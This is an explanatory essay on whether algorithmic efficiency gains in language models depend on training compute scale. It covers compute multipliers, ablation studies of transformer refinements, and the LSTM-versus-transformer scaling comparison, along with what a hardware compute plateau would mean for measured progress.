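# Algorithmic gains that depend on compute scale, and what remains of them when compute stops growing

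## What does it mean for an efficiency gain to depend on compute scale?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Hardware budgets have grown alongside it for more than a decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation required for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates this result as a 22,000-fold saving over the period.

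Such a figure may combine two kinds of improvement. Some reduce the compute a training run needs by the same fraction at any scale. A better training rule, for example, might save a third whether the run is a student's project or the largest in the industry. Others save little or nothing in a small run and a great deal in a large one. When these are included, part of what looks like a steady arrival of new ideas may be one older idea applied at a growing scale. Telling these cases apart takes a few definitions and some algebra.

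### Loss, and how it falls with compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make better predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues ran their own experiments mostly between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP and took 1.3×10²² FLOP as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023.

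Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of a common vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that typically gives the right token a one-in-thirty chance has a loss of 3.4. Loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since later stages of training can make a model much better at tasks with little effect on it, but it is the quantity researchers have measured cleanly at many scales.

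No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that no model can remove is the irreducible loss, E, which depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, not on the model. Researchers infer E from the shape of the loss curve. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for the web text in their experiments and cite others' fits on similar data that range from 1.68 to 2.01. At 1.9, even a perfect predictor would give the right token a probability of only about 15% on (geometric) average. More compute can reduce only the rest of the loss, L − E, called the reducible loss.

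A scaling law is a fitted formula for how that reduction goes. The usual one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, has a term for the size of the model and a term for the amount of data:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and P, Q, α and β are fitted constants. A fixed budget forces a trade-off, since a larger model leaves less compute for data. The best split keeps the two error terms in a constant ratio as the budget grows, so they shrink together, and the formula collapses into a power law in training compute C alone:

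L = E + A·C^(−a), with a = αβ/(α + β)

The number a is the scaling exponent. On a graph of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line, A sets its height and a its steepness. (All this presupposes that the developer knows the best split. Developers have got it wrong, at a cost that itself varied with scale.)

Exponents for language models are small, so a small difference between them greatly changes the compute needed to reach a given loss. With a = 0.05, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times more compute with a = 0.05, but about 100,000 times more with a = 0.06.

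### Two architectures

The comparison that has mattered most in practice is between two neural network designs, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. LSTMs led language modelling before the transformer, but their sequential design makes training hard to spread over many processors. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention, which lets each token draw directly on all earlier tokens, and it can process all positions of a passage at once. Almost all of today's language models are transformers. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to the LSTM and 0.093 to the transformer, but it is unclear how far to trust that gap outside the range of their experiments.

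### The compute multiplier

Suppose we train an old method (the reference algorithm) and a new one on the same text. The new method's compute multiplier, which much of the literature calls the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. On the graph, it is the horizontal distance between the two lines, and it follows from their formulas.

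Let the reducible loss of the old method be A·C^(−a) and that of the new method A′·C^(−a′). Train the new method with compute C and write K for the compute at which the old method does equally well. Then

A·K^(−a) = A′·C^(−a′)

and solving for K gives

K = (A/A′)^(1/a)·C^(a′/a)

The multiplier is K divided by C:

M(C) = (A/A′)^(1/a)·C^(a′/a − 1)

The irreducible loss has dropped out, since both methods face the same floor.

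If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the constant (A/A′)^(1/a). This is a scale-invariant gain. For example, if a = 0.05 for both methods and the new one has a reducible loss 5% lower at every budget, the multiplier is (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8, at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the exponents are so small, a 1% error in measuring the reducible loss becomes an error of about 22% in the multiplier.

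If the new method has the larger exponent, the power of C is positive, and the gain depends on scale because the multiplier grows without limit as runs get larger. With a = 0.05 and a′ = 0.06, the multiplier grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute raises it by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Over ten orders of magnitude of compute, even this 0.01 difference between the exponents raises the multiplier by a factor of 100.

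The new method need not be better at every compute scale. The lines cross where M(C) = 1, at C = (A′/A)^(1/(a′ − a)), and below that point the multiplier is less than one, so the new method is worse. If the toy method starts with a constant A′ that is 41% worse than the old A, the lines cross at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A researcher with less compute than that would see no gain and might well drop the idea.

The exponent need not change for a gain to depend on scale. Any change that makes the loss curves diverge will do, and a multiplier can also shrink as compute grows. But the practical difference is the same in every case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay, contrasts an algorithm that gives a multiplier of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and still 2 at 10²⁵ with one that goes from 2 to 1,000 over the same range. One test settles the constant multiplier, if one somehow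 knows beforehand that it is constant. The growing one has to be measured at many scales, and the scales at which it matters most are the ones that few people can afford. (Forethought's growing case would need a multiplier that rises as about C^0.27, slightly steeper than the toy example.)

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) give examples of both kinds in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They cite the optimiser Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters during training, as a gain of 40% in compute efficiency "across scales". The gain from their own method, which adds layers to a transformer partway through training, grows with compute. They give it a multiplier of 1.8 over a standard transformer at 1.2×10²¹ FLOP and project 2.7 at 10²⁵, a rise of about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. The 1.8 figure is for a budget eight times larger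 than any they used in fitting, and a model trained at that budget matched the predicted curve. The 2.7 figure is for a budget another 8,000 times larger, and nobody has checked it.

One complication affects almost every number in this literature. M(C) above takes C to be the compute of the new method. Gundlach and colleagues define their function the other way round: the old method uses compute C, and the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). Working through the same two power laws gives

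f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/a′)·C^(1 − a/a′)

which in the toy case goes as C^(1/6) and rises only 1.47 times for each tenfold increase. With the crossing at 10¹⁵ FLOP, the two conventions give these figures for the same pair of methods:

| Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier if this is the new method's compute | Multiplier if this is the old method's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 6.8 |
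| 10²² | 25 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 46 |

Both columns are correct. A new-method run of 10²⁵ FLOP matches an old-method run of 10²⁷, so the multiplier of 100 sits at 10²⁵ under one convention and at 10²⁷ under the other. The conventions agree for scale-invariant gains, which is probably why the literature long got by without stating which one it used. Chen and colleagues index the multiplier either by the loss that both methods reach or by the compute of the standard transformer, which is the old method. The new method's compute is the more natural index for questions about hardware limits, because it is the compute that a developer actually uses, while the old method's run is usually hypothetical and may be impossible. If the old method stops improving at some loss, it cannot match the new method below that loss with any amount of compute, and the multiplier is undefined beyond that point.

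In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the terms "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" for roughly the same distinction. They compare a method's performance at a baseline and a higher level of compute, and call the method compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at the baseline but gives large benefits at the higher level. This test is coarser than fitting two curves, and its result depends on which two levels the tester picks.

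### Effective compute, and what a plateau would do to it

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run of 10²² FLOP with methods ten times more efficient than the reference has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe how effective compute grows over time. If each year's innovations let developers reach a fixed performance with half of the previous year's compute, effective compute doubles every twelve months.

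That bookkeeping works as long as the gain depends only on the date. Ho and colleagues built their 2024 estimate on this assumption, with the effective size of models and datasets growing exponentially over time whatever the physical budget. They also fitted versions of their model in which progress could change the exponents. These predicted held-out data almost as well as the version they preferred, so the historical data could not settle which was right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and relates it to the logarithm of training compute by a straight line. Better algorithms raise the line in this model. The paper notes that they might also make it steeper, in which case the saving could be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but reports that here too there was not enough data to test this in detail.

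A scale-dependent gain makes part of the effect of added compute look like algorithmic progress. In the toy case, effective compute is C multiplied by something proportional to C^0.2, which makes it proportional to C^1.2. Ten times more physical compute therefore yields about sixteen times more effective compute. Someone who expects a tenfold increase will attribute the remaining factor of 1.58 to better algorithms, even though nobody has discovered any.

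This problem is worse when progress is measured over time, because compute budgets have grown so regularly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the toy method, invented once and never improved, would appear as about 33% algorithmic progress every year. Plotted by year, this would look the same as the progress of a laboratory that kept finding improvements.

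A compute plateau is a period in which the physical compute available for training stops growing. During a plateau, C is constant, so M(C) is too. The toy method would keep the multiplier it had reached (25 at 10²² FLOP, for example), but that multiplier's yearly growth would immediately drop from 33% to zero. A plateau would not affect a scale-invariant gain in this way, because its multiplier does not grow with compute. Any new scale-invariant improvement would be worth the same during a plateau as before it.

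Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the contrast in two stylised equations. The conventional one is

capability = efficiency × compute

where efficiency stands for the quality of the available algorithms. Hold compute fixed, and every doubling of efficiency still doubles capability, indefinitely. Their extreme alternative is

capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute

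Suppose compute is stuck at 100, in arbitrary units. Raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, just as in the conventional equation. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, does nothing, because no run is large enough to use the better algorithms. If compute then rose to 1,000, capability would jump to a million. The equation is meant as a limiting case, and no one has claimed that real algorithms have so hard a ceiling. But it isolates the mechanism at issue, in which better algorithms are available but have no effect until compute grows.

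If the largest past gains depended on scale, a plateau in hardware might also slow algorithmic progress. An efficiency multiplier that grew only because C grew must stop growing when C does. How much of past progress was of this kind has to be measured, but even then, curves fitted to past methods can't settle how fast algorithms would improve after a plateau. Researchers with growing budgets had good reason to look for methods that work well at scale, and it isn't clear what they would have found, or could still find, with fixed budgets.

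## How much do ordinary training improvements add when tested on small models?

An ablation is the most direct test of what a training method contributes. Researchers take a working recipe, return one component to its older form, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Small models take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat this for many components. Gundlach and colleagues did so for the main refinements of the transformer since 2017, while Sanderson and colleagues added refinements one at a time to a plain model. No single refinement in either set of experiments reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two.

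### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and up-to-date components. The smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. They used web text in passages of 128 tokens, with 20 tokens for each parameter, which takes about 1.6×10¹⁵ FLOP by the standard approximation. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a change can look bad merely because the old rate doesn't suit it, so they tried at least three rates for every variant. They compared the compute each variant needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

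| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best against worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range, and RMSNorm is a simplified form of it. The optimiser SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies one step size to all parameters, while the optimiser AdamW adapts the step for each parameter. Attention by itself does not depend on word order, so a transformer needs some encoding of position. The original sinusoidal method adds a fixed pattern for each position, whereas rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens.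 GeLU and SwiGLU are activation functions, the non-linear step inside each layer.

These sizes fit what people in the industry describe. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. The MIT list has no multiplier close to 10.

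The individual figures are uncertain. For rotary encoding, the MIT figure is a saving factor of 1.44, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier test that found 1.1 to 1.3. Sanderson and colleagues derived 1.7 from the original paper on the method, then measured 1.87 and 1.35 in experiments on two sizes of model. Some of this spread is expected, since the benefit probably depends on the length of the passages, and 128 tokens is very short.

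### Why the gains do not multiply

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that separate gains multiply, so a twofold saving and a threefold saving make a sixfold saving. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 design, by reverting four components at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations predicts that the modern model should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured a factor of 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

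The LSTM result is hardly separate evidence. It falls short of the prediction by a factor of 2.7, as does the comparison of the two transformers. Almost all of the shortfall seems to come from the four reverted components.

Ablating a finished recipe overstates the total gain when its components depend on one another. Suppose two changes together give a twofold gain but neither helps alone. Reverting either one loses the whole gain, so each appears to give a twofold gain, and multiplying them gives fourfold, twice the true total. If instead either change alone gives the full twofold gain, reverting one loses nothing, and the ablations show no gain from the pair. Gundlach and colleagues explain their result by dependence between components, with the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T did. They also point out that the best LSTMs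 often did better with plain SGD than with Adam, the close relative of AdamW that suits transformers.

But part of the shortfall comes from a change in measuring method. The separate gains come from individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that in individual runs the modern transformer beats the retro one by a factor of 2.7. The predicted 3.55 is only 1.3 times that. The 1.33 is also weakly supported because it is an extrapolation. The curves were fitted to data from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, but the modern transformer's curve reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 1.2×10¹⁵ FLOP.

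The choice between fitted curves and individual runs affects both the interaction effect and how the total gain over the LSTM is divided between the move to the retro transformer and the later refinements. At a fixed loss, multipliers along a chain of methods multiply exactly, so dividing one by another separates the two steps. With the fitted curves, the total gain is a factor of 7.9, of which the move to the transformer contributes a factor of about 5.9 and the refinements 1.33. With the individual runs, the total is 5.9, and the factors are 2.2 for the move and 2.7 for the refinements. So on small models the same experiments can make the refinements either a minor addition or the larger part of the progress.

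### Adding components to a small GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues used nanoGPT, a compact public program for training GPT-2-style models, to train models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained the baseline and each variant for 50,000 steps. The multiplier is 50,000 divided by the number of steps a variant needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they compared it with the baseline at the variant's best loss.

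| Method added to the baseline | Loss, 50M | Multiplier, 50M | Loss, 110M | Multiplier, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
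| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so it doesn't belong in a count of saved compute. It reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data between its large, slow memory and its small, fast one, and the result stays the same. Here it cut training from 106 minutes to 83 on the smaller model and from 484 to 320 on the larger. Its compute multiplier should be exactly 1, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, so the 1.06 measured on the smaller model gives an idea of the noise in these measurements. The well-known combined figure of 3.5 therefore comes from layer normalisation and rotary positions, which alone multiply to 3.43.

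Here, multiplying the separate gains predicts a total of 3.65 on the smaller model and 1.92 on the larger, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. This doesn't contradict the MIT result, because the experiments were designed differently. When components depend on one another, adding each to a plain baseline understates the total gain, while reverting each one overstates it. With only two active components, there is also less room for interaction.

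Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalisation and rotary positions as compute-independent, yet the combined multiplier halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The three methods together nevertheless lowered the loss more on the larger model, by 0.26 compared with 0.14 on the smaller one. The likely reason is that neither model was near the end of its training (a full-size nanoGPT run takes about 600,000 steps), and the larger one was still improving fast. When the baseline's loss is falling steeply, it can close even a large gap in a modest number of extra steps. A multiplier measured after a fixed number of steps depends on where in training the comparison stops, so two such multipliers cannot show whether the gain is constant across scale. Josephson, one of the experimenters, mentions only the 3.5 multiplier in his summary, and gives the model 165 million parameters, a size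 that appears nowhere in the paper.

The compute-dependent methods, multi-query and sparse attention, restrict how tokens draw on earlier ones in order to save memory or computation. They clearly hurt the smaller model. On the larger one their multipliers rose to just under 1, which Sanderson and colleagues read as the pattern they expected. But the published figures for the larger model conflict. Under the definition above, a variant that beats the baseline's final loss must have a multiplier of at least 1, and sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 where the baseline's best was 3.542. Multi-query attention also beat the baseline, though only barely. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters, by more than layer normalisation did, whereas the multipliers imply that it was still slightly harmful. Both methods did better on the larger model under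 either reading, but a trend between two points is weak evidence when one of them is in doubt.

### Do the gains stay constant as compute grows?

In the better test, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of modern and retro transformers, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern family and 0.089 for the retro family. The researchers regard these as nearly identical and conclude that the refinements are scale-invariant.

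Put into the formula for the compute multiplier, however, with the fitted constants of 74.9 for the retro transformer and 86.2 for the modern one, the two exponents give a gain that still grows:

M(C) = (74.9/86.2)^(1/0.089)·C^(0.093/0.089 − 1) ≈ 0.21·C^0.045

The gain is a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.6 at 10²⁰ and 2.0 at 10²², rising by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. The same calculation for the LSTM and the modern transformer gives a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase. At the rate training budgets have grown, the 11% rise would appear as algorithmic progress of 6% or 7% a year.

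It is doubtful whether the drift is real. The statistical error on each exponent is far smaller than the gap of 0.004, but Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the error to come from other sources, such as tuning and the choice of data. A separate study that used the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) on slightly different data found transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a spread more than three times the gap. Because the published figures are rounded, they are consistent with the gain growing by anything from 1.6 to 2.2 times between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. Rounding can also shift the multiplier at any single scale by 20% or more, which is probably why the formula gives about 1.0 at a loss of 5.3 where the paper has 1.33.

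"Scale-invariant" fairly describes what the experiments could detect, but scale invariance has not been established for large training runs. For 2023, at 1.3×10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a combined gain of 2.6× from all scale-invariant innovations. Mixture of experts accounts for 2× of this, which leaves 1.3× for the refinements, while their own fits would give the refinements about 2×. The difference is small compared with the 352× gain they attribute to the change of architecture at the same scale.

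Gundlach and colleagues tested the optimiser's effect on scaling separately. They trained transformers of different sizes with SGD, using settings from a recent study that had narrowed its gap to Adam, and found little difference in steepness between the SGD and AdamW loss curves. If so, AdamW's advantage of 1.67 would be about the same for any compute budget. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the SGD runs were unstable, their curve bends slightly early on, and the published list of fitted exponents has no entry for them. They also found it almost impossible to scale up an SGD-trained transformer with more than 128 passages in each training step. Large runs depend on processing many passages in parallel, so this is a practical disadvantage at scale that a FLOP count doesn't capture.

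Another check comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight processors of a fixed type. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by a coauthor of the MIT paper, compares the competition's methods at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and finds similar gains, slightly larger on the small model. Any trend with scale is therefore the opposite of the one in the MIT fits. The essay also acknowledges a selection effect in the MIT experiments, which covered refinements that had become historically important. A trick that helps small models but fades with scale would seldom have lasted long enough to be included.

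### What a loss of 5.3 can show

A model with a loss of 5.3 typically gives the right next token a probability of one in 200. At 3.28, the speedrun's target, the probability is one in 27. The MIT models are too weak for practical use, but that alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. Every variant used the same text and tokeniser, with comparable tuning, so the test isolates the effect of each component, which comparisons between published models cannot do. The scale is also only slightly smaller than in the papers that first explored many of these methods. For a researcher with about 10¹⁵ FLOP available, the ablations are a reasonable guide to how much the last decade's refinements help.

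The ablations are a guide for anyone with more compute only if the multipliers stay constant as compute grows. The ablations can't establish that, and the scaling runs that support it stop around 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the more general point that whether a method looks scale-dependent may depend on the scales tested.

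This kind of test cannot show some benefits. Rotary encoding has little chance to help on passages of 128 tokens, and because the threshold is one that the weakest variant can reach, the test measures stronger variants only early in their training. The largest benefit it misses is probably stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and the learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. A component that keeps a very expensive run from failing would show almost no benefit in a small run that was never at risk of failing.

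### How much the ablations leave out

The MIT list is short and ends in 2023. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, Steven Byrnes used it to estimate that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer itself and the 2022 correction to data scaling, have contributed a factor of about 10 since 2018. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in training language models, reached this figure by combining rough guesses. An earlier version of the essay gave 3 to 5, and Byrnes raised it after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the MIT group had not tested, and estimated that the Muon optimiser alone gives a factor of about 2. An author of the MIT paper replied that such methods fall outside the period it covers.

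The speedrun suggests that there was more to find. Its starting point, a 2024 reimplementation of GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, through rotary encoding, Muon and many smaller changes. Training time therefore fell nineteenfold with model size and data fixed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which used AI models to estimate FLOP from the competition's records, estimates that nearly all of the competition's gains are reductions in FLOP and not just in time. Some of the gain won't carry over to other settings, since contributors tune to one target, and the competition's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

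The essay also compares the 2.85x gain that the MIT experiments predict for 2019 to 2023 with a 6.77x gain inferred from the speedrun. This comparison doesn't directly test the ablations, because the speedrun records begin in 2024. The 6.77x figure assumes that the roughly 30x gain between GPT-2 and the 2026 records arrived at a steady factor of 1.61 a year, but contributors may have found much of it after 2023.

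Gundlach and colleagues generously estimated the total gain for small models up to 2023. They multiplied the measured 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM by estimates from other people's work: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers. The tokeniser figure is probably too high. Byrnes traces it to a comparison with a tokeniser built on English alone and then applied to many languages, and finds that a recent tokeniser compresses text at most 15% better than GPT-2's. Gundlach and colleagues' own interaction result also suggests that multiplying the factors overstates the combined gain. Even so, the total is only 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold saving in the historical estimate.

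## Does the transformer's lead over the LSTM grow with compute?

The ordinary refinements account for too little of the historical saving. Either the historical estimate is too high or most of the saving came from elsewhere, most obviously from the move from the LSTM to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain for the transformer over the LSTM on small models and found that the gain rises with compute. If the trend continues, it passes 1,000-fold at 2023 budgets. The rise is clear within the range they tested, but the 1,000-fold figure assumes that a small LSTM's loss curve would stay straight for another eight orders of magnitude. Newer recurrent networks, which like the LSTM read text by updating a fixed-size memory, show no comparable deficit against the transformer.

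### Why the lead might grow

Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as compute-dependent mainly because it can process a whole passage in parallel, which they regard as its key benefit. Parallel processing saves time, but a compute multiplier measures arithmetic operations. The LSTM's sequential design explains why nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP, but not why its loss should fall more slowly with each extra FLOP.

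The LSTM's fixed-size memory is a better candidate. An LSTM layer with u units stores 2u numbers and has about 8u² parameters, so a layer with 100 times more parameters has only ten times more memory. A transformer's memory grows with every token it reads, although *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) notes that the computation for attention grows with the square of the passage length. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model with seven billion parameters reading a passage of 32,000 tokens, one full attention layer stores 512 megabytes, while one layer of the modern recurrent type it uses stores about 1 megabyte.

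In a direct test of recall, small models had to report one entry from a long list of bits. The transformer stayed almost perfect. A purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. If larger models are better at using distant details, a limited memory would hurt an LSTM more as models grow. This is plausible, but a synthetic recall test is weak evidence of how fast the loss on ordinary text falls.

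Sanderson and colleagues also argue that attention's overhead is impractical at low compute, which would make the transformer worse in small runs and better in large ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a transformer's arithmetic. Comparing each token with the others in the passage adds a fraction n/(12d) to the rest of the arithmetic, where n is the passage length and d the width of the network. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that is 67% at a width of 128 and 2% at a width of 4,096. Over this range, shrinking the overhead saves less than a factor of two in arithmetic. It can't produce a lead that keeps growing, because there is nothing more to gain once the overhead is gone.

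### The MIT scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters alongside the modern and retro transformers they used to test the later refinements. They trained every model on C4, a public collection of web text, with the same tokeniser and the same 128-token passages.

The LSTM recipe came mostly from a 2017 study of well-tuned language models, which had found a single layer competitive at about ten million parameters. To check the choice of a single layer, the researchers also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every scale and whose loss fell more slowly with compute. The researchers also removed dropout from the old recipe. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. In a test on a small LSTM, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it.

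The researchers tuned the learning rate the same way for each family. At each of 11 model widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and estimated the best one by fitting a parabola to the results. They then fitted a formula for the best rate as a function of model size and used it to set the rate in the full runs.

A full run used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so each model trained past the point where a larger one would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. The lowest loss that any model size reached at each level of compute forms the family's frontier of best performance. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to this frontier from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

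| Family | Scaling exponent a | Constant A | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

By these fits, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and 2,400 times as much for the retro transformer. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far less than the 0.022 gap between these two models' exponents. A straight line fits the LSTM points less well than the transformer points, so the LSTM's slope is the least certain of the three.

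The modern transformer's lead over the LSTM grows even without extrapolating far, from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. The 29 probably includes some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 at about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the standard approximation.

### From small runs to the budgets of 2023

The retro transformer is the better one to use for the effect of the architecture alone, since the modern one includes the later refinements. Putting the two fits into the formula for the compute multiplier gives

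M(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067)·C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁵·C^0.328

where C is the transformer's training compute. The multiplier rises by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss it reaches | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.7 | 1.4×10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.8 | 6.2×10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.1 | 2.8×10²² | 280 |
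| 1.3×10²² | 2.7 | 1.8×10²⁵ | 1,400 |

The last row uses the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023. They estimate a factor of 1,309 at that budget, the product of 352 for a transformer trained with the division of compute that was standard in 2020 and 3.7 for correcting that division later. Rounding in the published exponents probably explains the rest of the difference from 1,400. For 2017 budgets they estimate a factor of 77, slightly more than the 60 that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transition.

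The figure of 1,309 is measured from the transformer's compute, but the paper's formal definition uses the LSTM's. With that definition, the same fits give about 230.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP in the table's last row would train an LSTM of about 390 billion parameters. If it had one layer, like the fitted LSTMs, that layer would have about 220,000 units, whereas the widest LSTM in the experiment had 384. Only the first row is close to anything the researchers trained. The other rows assume that both lines stay straight, and the LSTM's line has to be extended much further than the transformer's.

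### Other comparisons of the two architectures

The closest thing to an independent replication is a study of speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next stretch of sound. They found exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, with the same irreducible loss for both. Halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times more compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times more for the transformer. Under these exponents, the transformer's multiplier grows about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.1-fold in the MIT experiment.

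The MIT group may have handicapped its LSTMs by keeping them to one layer, but Droppo and Elibol deepened theirs as they widened them, and the transformer still had the steeper curve. But they give no error bars for the slopes, and their loss measures errors in sound features, not in predicted tokens. Both experiments found that the transformer's lead grows, though they differ on where it begins. Droppo and Elibol found the LSTM better at small sizes, whereas in the MIT fits the lines cross at about 3×10¹² FLOP, which is too little to train any useful language model, so the transformer leads at every useful scale.

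Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but did worse on later tokens, as one would expect from their limited memory. Kaplan and colleagues compared the models by number of parameters, so their results don't give an exponent for compute. But the results suggest that the MIT experiment, which used passages of only 128 tokens, missed part of the transformer's advantage.

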